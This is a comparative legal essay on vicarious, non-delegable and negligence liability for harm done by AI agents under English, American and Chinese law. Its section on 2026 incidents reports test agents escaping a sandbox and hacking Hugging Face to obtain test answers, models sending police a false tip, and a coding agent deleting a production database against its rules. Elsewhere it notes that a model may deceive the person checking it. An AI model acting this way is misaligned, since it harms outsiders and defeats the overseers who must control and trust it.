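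An employer that has paid damages can in theory recover the money from the employee. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed an employer, whose insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name, to recover from a driver who had backed a lorry into his father. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims against employees who were merely careless, so the cost normally stays with the employer and its insurer.

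### Duties that a contractor cannot take over

*Barclays* confirms that a principal is not vicariously liable for a true independent contractor. A victim can sometimes still hold the principal liable by showing that the principal itself owed a *non-delegable duty*. A principal with such a duty may hire someone else to do the work, but it remains liable if that person does it carelessly.

The leading case is *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013). Annie Woodland, aged ten, suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson in Essex in 2000. The education authority employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard, who worked for an outside business, and argued that it only had to choose a competent contractor. The Supreme Court held, before any trial of the facts, that a claim based on the wider duty was arguable in law. A judge later found the teacher and the lifeguard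 negligent and the authority liable.

Lord Sumption described five features of such cases. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone similarly dependent on the defendant's protection. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care, and from it a court can infer a duty to protect the claimant, beyond the ordinary duty not to cause harm. The claimant has no say in how the defendant performs that duty. The defendant has delegated part of it to a contractor, together with the control over the claimant that goes with it. The contractor was negligent in performing that part.

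Lady Hale argued for the non-delegable duty by imagining three children hurt in swimming lessons through the same kind of carelessness. The first attends a private school that has arranged lessons at another school's pool, the second a state school whose authority employs the swimming staff, and the third a small state school that uses a contractor. Without the duty, only the third child would be unable to sue her school, and Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would find that baffling. The comparison could be extended to a fourth child, watched by an automated lifeguard.

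An older group of non-delegable duties covers dangerous work. In 1934 the Court of Appeal held a company liable when a photographer it had hired set fire to a cinema's curtains with magnesium flash powder, because the work was dangerous by nature. Judges have since limited this liability to exceptionally dangerous activities, and Lord Sumption thought the distinctions in the old cases might need re-examining.

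### Why software falls outside vicarious liability

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to the statement, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because software cannot itself commit a wrong.

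English courts have held employers liable for helpers whom the victim could not sue, but under present law that does not make principals vicariously liable for AI agents. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953) a woman fell through a trapdoor that her husband had left open in the pub where both of them worked. Spouses could not then sue each other for negligence, but the Court of Appeal held the employer liable. The husband had been careless, and the law only barred his wife from suing him, whereas software owes no duty that it could breach. A court could extend the doctrine to software only by attributing the helper's *acts* to the principal and then asking whether the principal would have been careless if it had done them itself. Some English judges once explained vicarious liability that way, but the Supreme Court now describes it as liability for a tort that a third party committed.

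A victim harmed by an AI agent may still be able to trace the harm to a careless person. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that an employer is vicariously liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI, just as with any other tool. If an operator's employee gave an AI agent permissions that no competent engineer would have granted, the operator cannot defend itself by showing that it trained the employee carefully. The operator is therefore strictly liable for some accidents involving AI agents, but only where an employee was at fault.

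The Taskforce added non-delegable duties to the final version after consulting on a draft. Its example is a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. According to *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), the trust could not defend an injured patient's claim by blaming the developer for a defect, though it could seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. Mishcon de Reya reports that this holds even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

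It is uncertain how far the non-delegable duty in *Woodland* covers harm done by AI tools. That duty was breached only if the contractor was negligent, but a diagnostic tool may be defective even if its developer took every reasonable precaution. If a hospital must only ensure that reasonable care is taken of the patient, a patient harmed by such a defect loses. If it must keep the patient safe from the tool, its duty is stricter than the one in *Woodland*. English courts will have to choose between these duties, and the choice will matter most for hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes.

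### Proving that the operator was careless

Everyone else must prove negligence by showing that the operator owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable operator, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

The Law Commission argues in *AI and the Law* that a negligence claim may not fail on foreseeability just because nobody can predict an AI agent's individual mistakes. The victim need not show that anyone could have foreseen how the accident would happen, only that it was a foreseeable risk of the activity, and even a small risk can count. In the Law Commission's example of the household robot that injures an infant, it might be obvious that a robot moving around the same rooms as a child could hurt the child somehow. The paper also raises the opposite worry, that every harm from unpredictable software might count as foreseeable because "with AI, unexpected outcomes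 are expected".

Most cases will therefore depend on whether the operator took reasonable precautions. The Law Commission thinks it might be hard to prove negligence against a healthcare provider that used a diagnostic system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably. But the Taskforce thinks a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and Whittaker writes that a professional might be liable for mistakes such as choosing an unsuitable model, doing too little due diligence or failing to test the output. A professional might also be negligent for not using AI where competent colleagues would have used it. If this rule spread beyond the professions, a building operator might have to justify keeping a human technician instead of using AI.

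Proving causation may also require expensive experts, and the developer may treat the relevant data as a trade secret. The Taskforce regards these difficulties as familiar. Where several careless parties contributed to one harm, a court may ask whether each made a material contribution, instead of requiring the victim to prove that the harm would not have happened without each one's carelessness. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. Both can be liable although neither would have caused the harm alone.

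English procedure helps the victim more than German procedure does. Parties to a lawsuit must generally disclose relevant documents even if these damage their own case, so an operator would have to hand over its logs and purchasing files. Judges may also infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen if the people in control took care. They first did so clearly in an 1865 case about bags of sugar that fell on a customs officer outside a warehouse. The operator can answer this inference with a plausible explanation, and a judge may hesitate to draw it about a new technology when nobody yet knows how often the technology fails under careful management.

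### What is settled and what is under review

As of December 2026, neither the Taskforce's statement nor the Law Commission's paper is law. The Law Commission published its paper in July 2025 to start a discussion and proposed no reforms in it. It discusses giving some AI systems legal personality, which it calls perhaps a radical option. This might close liability gaps, but developers might also use such systems as "liability shields", and a system would need its own money to be worth suing. The Law Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough to justify this.

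The Taskforce's statement is more detailed, and its overall message is that existing principles are enough, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). It does not bind judges, but it is likely to carry weight because courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, and few cases on AI liability have yet reached them. But in September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the less powerful firms that deploy their systems. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's AI rules.

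The Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually will not be liable for unforeseeable uses. Pinsent Masons points out that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

Law reform is under way only for defective products. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for them, but the Taskforce thinks that pure software probably falls outside the Act. The Law Commission's *Product liability* describes a provisional proposal to treat AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them. Courts could also presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, unless the defendant disproved it. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the final report is due in late 2027. Parliament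 would then have to legislate.

### A chatbot's promise: Moffatt v Air Canada

A small Canadian case from 2024 shows how a common-law tribunal can hold a firm liable for its software without vicarious liability. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating the real policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to give the reduction.

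Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

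The fault was thus the airline's own, but the tribunal needed little evidence of it. Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal inferred fault largely from the wrong answer. Other Canadian tribunals need not follow the decision, and a company that could show thorough testing might do better. A court in Hangzhou rejected a user's claim over a chatbot's false answer because it found that the provider had taken reasonable care.

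English law would probably reach the same result as the Canadian tribunal. Since 1964 it has allowed claims for money lost through a careless statement if the speaker assumed responsibility for it. The Taskforce thinks a firm will generally be liable if it presented a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise firms to warn users that a chatbot's answers may be wrong. A customer who signed a contract because of a false statement has a stronger claim. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the other party must pay unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. A firm that never saw its chatbot's answer would find it difficult to prove that it believed the answer.

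### The test case under English law

The pharmacy wins in version (a) because the technician is an employee, adjusting the plant is the technician's job, and a careful technician would not have chosen that setting. The operator cannot defend itself by showing that it checked the records weekly. The pharmacy does not have to identify the technician, as long as whoever made the mistake was the operator's employee.

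In version (b) the maintenance firm is an independent business like the doctor in *Barclays*, so the operator is not vicariously liable. The pharmacy was never in the operator's care, so the operator owes it no duty of the *Woodland* kind, and the rule for exceptionally dangerous work does not cover setting a cooling plant. The operator also chose an established firm, so a claim against the operator will probably fail. The pharmacy can sue the maintenance firm, which is strictly liable for its own technician.

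Version (c) is an ordinary negligence claim. The operator owes a duty not to damage the goods next door, and overheating is a foreseeable result of a wrong setting. The dispute will be about whether a reasonable operator would have installed an alarm, narrowed the range of settings or checked every night. The pharmacy must prove that a reasonable operator would have taken such a precaution, using the disclosed logs. If the judge agrees that a nightly check was necessary, causation is established, because the check would have caught the error. If the judge finds only that the operator should have investigated the product more thoroughly before buying it, the claim may fail, because the product was reputable and an investigation might have found nothing.

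The pharmacy therefore has a good chance against the operator in version (c), but it was certain to win for the same mistake in version (a). By replacing the technician with an AI agent, the operator has exchanged strict liability for fault liability. The proposed reform of product liability may not help the pharmacy against the developer either, because a pharmacy's stock is purely commercial. The 1987 Act covers property damage only if the property is meant for private use, and the Law Commission proposes to add property with mixed private and professional uses.

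As a neighbour, the pharmacy might also sue in *nuisance*, the tort that protects land against interference from next door, though this claim is less promising than the German one between neighbours. In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), heat from a cellar spoiled brown paper stored on the floor above, and the owner of the paper lost because the heat would not have harmed ordinary goods. Courts today ask instead whether the damage was foreseeable, which gives the owner of heat-sensitive vaccines a better argument, especially if the operator knew that a pharmacy was next door. But a nuisance is usually a continuing state of affairs, and this happened on a single night.

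In all three versions the operator can ask the court to reduce the damages if the pharmacy was careless with its own stock, for instance by ignoring a temperature alarm. The Taskforce confirms that this defence also applies to harm from AI.

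## United States: employers, contractors and software treated as a tool

In the United States, as in England, an employer must pay for an employee's carelessness at work even if it chose and supervised that employee well. American tort law is mostly state law made by judges, so it varies somewhat between states. Lawyers usually start from the *Restatements*, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the rules that state courts apply. The Restatements bind no court, but judges often cite them and sometimes adopt whole sections. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) covers principals and the people who act for them, and the Restatements of Torts contain the rules on contractors.

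### Employers and the scope of employment

Under section 7.07 of the agency Restatement, an employer is vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits within the *scope of employment*. An employee is a helper whose manner of working the principal has the right to control. Employees act within the scope when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A courier who speeds to finish a round is within the scope, but one who borrows the van to move a friend's furniture on a Sunday is not. The American definition depends partly on what the employee intended, whereas the English test depends on the connection with authorised work.

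Some judges look at the employer's activity instead. The best-known example is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968). A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn for repairs. One night a sailor named Lane came back drunk from shore leave and turned wheels on the drydock wall that opened valves and flooded the tanks on one side of the dock. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. The drydock's owner sued the government, which argued that Lane had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard in any way.

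Judge Henry Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, held the government liable. He thought that a test based on the employee's motive no longer explained the results that courts reached. He also doubted the economic argument that liability prevents accidents, since the drydock's owner could have put locks on the valves. In his view the rule rests on a widely shared sense that a business cannot fairly disown accidents "characteristic of its activities". He found the damage characteristic because sailors go ashore and drink, and they have to cross the drydock to get back to their ship. The government would not have been liable, he said, if Lane had set fire to the bar or caused an accident in the street, because sailors create no greater risk in those places than anyone else.

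Friendly called this a test of foreseeability, but it differs from the one used in negligence. The court asked whether damage of that general kind is a risk that comes with keeping a crew on a ship in a drydock, not whether a careful commander would have guarded against a sailor turning those wheels. An operator that cannot predict an AI agent's next mistake may still know what kinds of mistakes to expect, and under *Bushey* that would be enough to meet the test.

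Not all courts have followed *Bushey*, and those that use similar tests do not always reach predictable results. In 1991 California's Supreme Court held the city of Los Angeles liable for an on-duty police officer's rape of a driver he had stopped. Four years later it refused to hold a hospital vicariously liable for a technician's sexual assault of a patient during an ultrasound examination.

Under section 7.05, a principal is also liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling a helper. This matters most when the helper acted outside the scope of employment, for example when a security firm hires a guard with a record of violence and the guard attacks a tenant over a private quarrel. As under section 831 of the German Civil Code, the court examines the principal's own care, but the American victim has to prove that the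 principal was careless.

### Contractors and dangerous work

A principal is normally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, but there are many exceptions. In 1937 the Minnesota Supreme Court said that the rule mattered mainly as a preamble to a list of its exceptions.

Under some exceptions, a principal is liable for its own fault: carelessly picking an incompetent contractor, giving dangerous orders, or keeping control over part of the work and using that control badly. Others make the principal liable without fault for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for work that carries a "peculiar risk" unless someone takes special precautions. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) gives the example of a firm that hires a haulier. If the load is ordinary goods, the firm is not liable when the driver speeds, because speeding is an everyday danger of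 the road. If the load is giant logs weighing several tons, the firm is liable when the haulier fails to fasten them properly.

Under another exception, in section 422 of the same Restatement, an owner in possession of a building who hires a contractor to work on it is liable for the building's unsafe condition as if the owner had done the work. The rule protects people outside the property as well as those on it, which may help the pharmacy.

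These exceptions could also make a principal liable when its contractor uses AI agents. A victim might argue that letting software run machinery without a person watching creates a peculiar risk that the principal should have recognised. This argument seems plausible for an AI agent operating a crane over a street, but much less so for one that schedules repairs.

### Why a program is not an agent

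An AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor in American law. Section 1.01 of the Restatement of Agency defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. According to a comment on section 1.04, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument.

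Treating software as a tool helps victims because the user cannot blame the program as if it were another person. For example, an order sent by a purchasing program is the buyer's own order. But it also hurts victims, because people are not automatically liable for harm done with their tools. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning has usually not been negligent, so an injured pedestrian has no claim against the driver. If a program is like the brakes, the victim has to show that its user was careless or sue the manufacturer over a defect.

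The words "at present" date from 2006, when programs mostly followed rules that people had written. The American Law Institute has since begun a project on civil liability for AI, and state courts are free to depart from the comment.

### Mobley v Workday: the software vendor as the employers' agent

The best-known American case involving both AI and agency law concerns the role of Workday, a business software company, rather than the role of its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with firms that screened applicants on Workday's platform. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) reports that every firm rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

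Federal statutes forbid employers to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability. Workday was not considering Mobley for a job of its own, but the statutes also treat an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, let the case proceed on that basis. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted that Workday could be an agent because it was plausible that its customers had handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

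The judge distinguished such a system from a spreadsheet, which an employer can use to sort applicants by its own criteria without delegating any decision. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that she also wanted to avoid a loophole. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory.

Workday is thus a contractor to which employers delegated a task, and Mobley sued it for breaching a duty that the law places mainly on those employers. The ruling does not treat software as an agent and is compatible with the Restatement. It does not carry over directly to ordinary accidents, because it depends on how particular statutes define "employer". Mobley's claims are for *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, so he does not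 have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, it preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim on 16 May 2025, so other rejected applicants aged forty or over could join. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had accepted that reading. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* described the separate request to certify a class as still pending.

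### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature enacted this rule in 2025 through Assembly Bill 316, and it has applied since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

The same section lets the defendant raise any other defence, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was wholly or partly at fault. The claimant must still prove everything that an ordinary tort claim requires. If a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, the firm using it cannot argue that it did not cause the accident because the robot chose the route by itself, but it can argue that it tested the robot properly, that nobody could have foreseen the manoeuvre, or that the cyclist ran a red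 light.

The forbidden argument is hard to separate from the permitted ones, because a firm that calls an error unforeseeable will often explain that the system produced it without human involvement. A judge would probably allow that explanation as evidence of how much care was possible, but not as a reason to blame the software instead of the firm. Under American causation rules, a third person's unexpected act can sometimes relieve an earlier careless party of liability, and AB 316 stops defendants from treating software as that third person. The argument was already weak under the Restatement's view of programs, so the law mainly saves claimants from having to contest it before a jury.

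### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the test answers, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. In August *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic had also breached outside organisations during tests. In October *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing.

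If employees had attacked Hugging Face, their employer would probably have been vicariously liable. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. An employee who disobeys instructions in order to pass the employer's test is still serving the employer's purpose, so section 7.07 would probably cover the act. The argument for liability is even stronger under *Bushey*, because an escape that harms outsiders is a characteristic risk of testing hacking skills. Because the attackers were programs, lawyers have had to find other grounds for liability.

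Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its main claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI's unlawful and unfair practices forced it to divert work and resources to the Hugging Face hack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group also alleges violations of a state statute on computer access, saying that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. To accept that the agents acted knowingly, a judge would have to attribute a state of mind to software, which fits badly with treating it as a tool. The allegation about employees and officers is conventional, but the group will need evidence of what particular people knew.

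California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, also under the Unfair Competition Law, and added a claim for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a passage alleging that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem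 that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also said that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The earlier incidents matter whatever the legal basis of a claim, because a firm that has seen its agents escape dozens of times can hardly call the next escape unexpected. For the same reason, the victim might well win an ordinary negligence claim. Neither lawsuit, however, is a claim by Hugging Face for compensation. The law group wants a court order, and the attorney general also wants civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits. The lawsuits will therefore do little to clarify how much care an operator owes a stranger whose property its AI agent damages.

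Hacking laws are harder to apply because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly suited to AI agents, although Ohm does not regard agents as independent of their creators. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by Stanciuc, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, yet nobody would be liable under current law. That is most likely where a statute requires intent and no person had it. Someone may still owe compensation, because negligence does not require intent.

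Members of Congress have responded with bills, none of which is law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed one that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to set reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which would be a form of fault liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

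### The Federal Trade Commission chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. He argued that existing law should come first. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson also said that where companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

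The idea of a tool matches the Restatement, but the factual claim is too simple. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, breaking explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. Brinsa points out that the agent could do this because the company's systems gave it enough access to delete the data and did not ask for a second confirmation. A log would show that the agent disobeyed its rules, but somebody could still have been careless in granting the access.

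Ferguson's remarks are not law, and the chairman's record suggests a narrower view than the headlines did. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use its product unlawfully. The FTC set the order against Rytr aside in December 2025. It is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and planned to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. An investigation may produce useful evidence, but private victims cannot sue under the FTC's statute.

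Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, share Ferguson's dislike of the vocabulary. They argue that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour and neglect the test environment and management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, notes that California could sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but worries that a future agent might hold its own money, copy itself to a rented server and leave no trace of who started it. Lopez acknowledges that nobody has documented such a system. All the approaches discussed here would fail against it because the victim would not know whom to sue.

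### Employee, risky agent or ordinary product

Anat Lior proposes in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that courts apply vicarious liability to AI by analogy. Lior compares several models, including products, animals and "electronic persons", and concludes that the principal-agent relationship fits best. The person the AI works for would be strictly liable, as an employer is for an employee.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, so Lior's analogy needs a standard for judging the software. Without one, an operator would have to pay even for harm that a careful employee would also have caused. A court could ask whether a human doing the same thing would have been careless. Scope of employment is another problem, because the Restatement's definition depends on what the employee intended. *Bushey* would suit the analogy better than section 7.07, since a judge can decide whether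 an accident is characteristic of a business without having to identify an intention in the software.

Lior's analogy also assumes that the operator has something like an employer's control. An employer can retrain or reassign a clerk. A firm that rents an AI agent can restrict its permissions but usually cannot repair the model, so making the operator strictly liable will not directly correct the fault. Strict liability may still lead operators to buy better products or to bargain with developers over who bears the cost.

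Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, so a firm might escape them by replacing people with programs that have no intentions. They therefore want the law to use objective standards, such as reasonable care, strict liability, or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its conduct. In their view, the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI are responsible, and nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using software in place of a person.

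This answers the problem with the hacking statutes more directly than Lior does, at least in civil cases. The drawback is greater in criminal law, where a presumption of intent could treat a careless engineer like a deliberate burglar. For accidents, which seldom depend on intent, the proposal doesn't settle whether a court should compare the software's decision with what a careful person would have done or ask whether the firm reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Under the first test, a firm that tested and monitored its software well could still be liable for a decision that no careful person would have made. The principle against lowering one's duty favours that test, since a court would judge an employee the same way.

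In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch uses an economic analysis to argue that AI is much like other products and that existing tort law needs only specific adjustments. Uncertain causation, for example, is familiar from medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that the patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American producers are strictly liable, so the argument relies on product liability as well as negligence.

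The Hugging Face incident partly supports Herbosch. If OpenAI knew of dozens of earlier escapes, a court can handle the case by asking what a careful laboratory would have done next. Cases where harm occurs even though everyone took reasonable care are harder. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The Law Commission's remarks on liability gaps imply that some remaining risk does not prove the law has failed. However, as in England, a firm that replaces staff with software becomes liable only for fault instead of strictly, which leaves victims worse off.

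*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how existing rules could apply at each stage of delegation. A principal that picks an AI agent without reasonable checks may be liable for negligent selection. If that AI agent hands parts of the task to other AI agents, the more likely claim is negligent supervision. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the task, and supervising an AI agent is harder than supervising a person because a model may flatter or deceive the person who checks its work.

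Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control to trigger vicarious liability, but recognise that present AI agents cannot agree to act for anyone. This is one reason other scholars prefer to make AI providers strictly liable as manufacturers. Providers can often prevent a defect at lower cost than users, who may be unable to detect or correct it, but providers object that they cannot foresee every use. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users should divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable. Such a contract settles who finally bears the cost, but it does not remove the claims of third parties who did not sign it.

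### The test case under American law

In version (a) the pharmacy wins against the operator. The employee was doing assigned work carelessly, so section 7.07 applies. The operator's weekly look at the records is irrelevant.

In version (b) the operator can rely on the contractor rule, because it picked an established firm, did not direct the work, and had no reason to regard a change of temperature setting as peculiarly dangerous. The pharmacy's best argument is section 422, under which the operator would be liable for an unsafe building as if it had done the maintenance itself. A judge might object that the fault lay in a setting and not in the condition of the structure, and states differ in how far they follow the section. As in England, the claim against the maintenance firm is much more likely to succeed.

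In version (c) the pharmacy must normally prove that the operator was negligent. American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss, a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Suppose a nightly check costs 20 euros and would prevent a loss of 200,000. Omitting it would be careless if the chance of such a fault on any night exceeded one in 10,000. Records of earlier faults would therefore be valuable evidence. Before trial the pharmacy can demand the operator's logs and question its staff under oath, so it depends much less than a German claimant would on what the operator chooses to reveal. If the facts are in dispute, a jury usually decides whether the operator was careless.

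In California, the operator could not argue in its defence that the AI agent changed the setting autonomously. It could still argue that a weekly check was reasonable, which is its main defence in any state. The scholarly approaches would lead to different results.

| Approach | What the court would examine in version (c) | Result against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Lior | Whether an employer would pay if an employee had made the same mistake | The pharmacy wins, as in version (a) |
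| Ayres and Balkin | Whether the software's decision, or the operator's reduction of risk, met an objective standard | The pharmacy wins if the court judges the decision; otherwise the result depends on the missing nightly check |
| Herbosch | Whether the operator was negligent, with a possible product claim against the developer | Depends on the missing nightly check |
| Gabison and Xian | Whether the operator selected and supervised the AI agent with reasonable care | Selection was probably adequate; supervision depends on the missing nightly check |

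Being a neighbour helps the pharmacy less than it would in Germany. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who unintentionally interferes with a neighbour's use of land is liable in private nuisance only if the conduct was negligent, reckless or abnormally dangerous. To recover for an overheated plant room, the pharmacy would therefore have to prove the same carelessness again.

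## China: strict liability for staff, fault liability for AI

Chinese employers, like English and American ones, must pay for their employees' mistakes at work even if they chose and supervised those employees well. For harm done by AI, the Supreme People's Court told judges in September 2026 to hold a firm liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. Both rules rest on the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The Court also issues *judicial interpretations*, which are general rules for how lower courts must apply a statute, and doesn't have to wait for a suitable case to do so.

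### Fault as the default

Fault liability is the default in Chinese tort law. Under the first paragraph of article 1165 of the Civil Code, a person who intentionally or carelessly infringes another's rights must pay for the damage. A court may apply presumed fault (article 1165, second paragraph) or strict liability (article 1166) only where a statute provides for it.

Statutes provide for the stricter standards fairly often. If a flowerpot falls off a windowsill, the building's owner, manager or user must pay unless they prove they were not at fault. Strict liability applies to producers of defective products and to people who carry out highly dangerous activities such as blasting. But a judge can make a victim's claim easier only if an article allows it. German judges had more freedom when they shifted the burden of proof to the vaccine manufacturer in the fowl pest case.

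### Employees, dispatched workers and contractors

Article 1191 makes an employer liable when its staff harm someone while carrying out a work task. The Code's term is "employing unit", which includes companies, public bodies and other organisations. If a hotel porter drops a trunk on a guest's foot, the hotel must pay even if it trained the porter thoroughly. The porter's conduct must normally be wrongful, so the hotel would not have to pay if the guest had pulled the trunk off the trolley.

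An employer that has paid damages can recover them from an employee who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A hotel might recover from a porter who was drunk, but not from one who was merely clumsy. The Tort Liability Law of 2009, which the Code replaced, already made employers strictly liable but did not mention recovering damages from employees.

Many Chinese firms also use *dispatched workers*, whom an agency formally employs and sends to work under a client's direction. If a dispatched worker harms someone on the job, the client must pay. The agency pays a share only if it was at fault.

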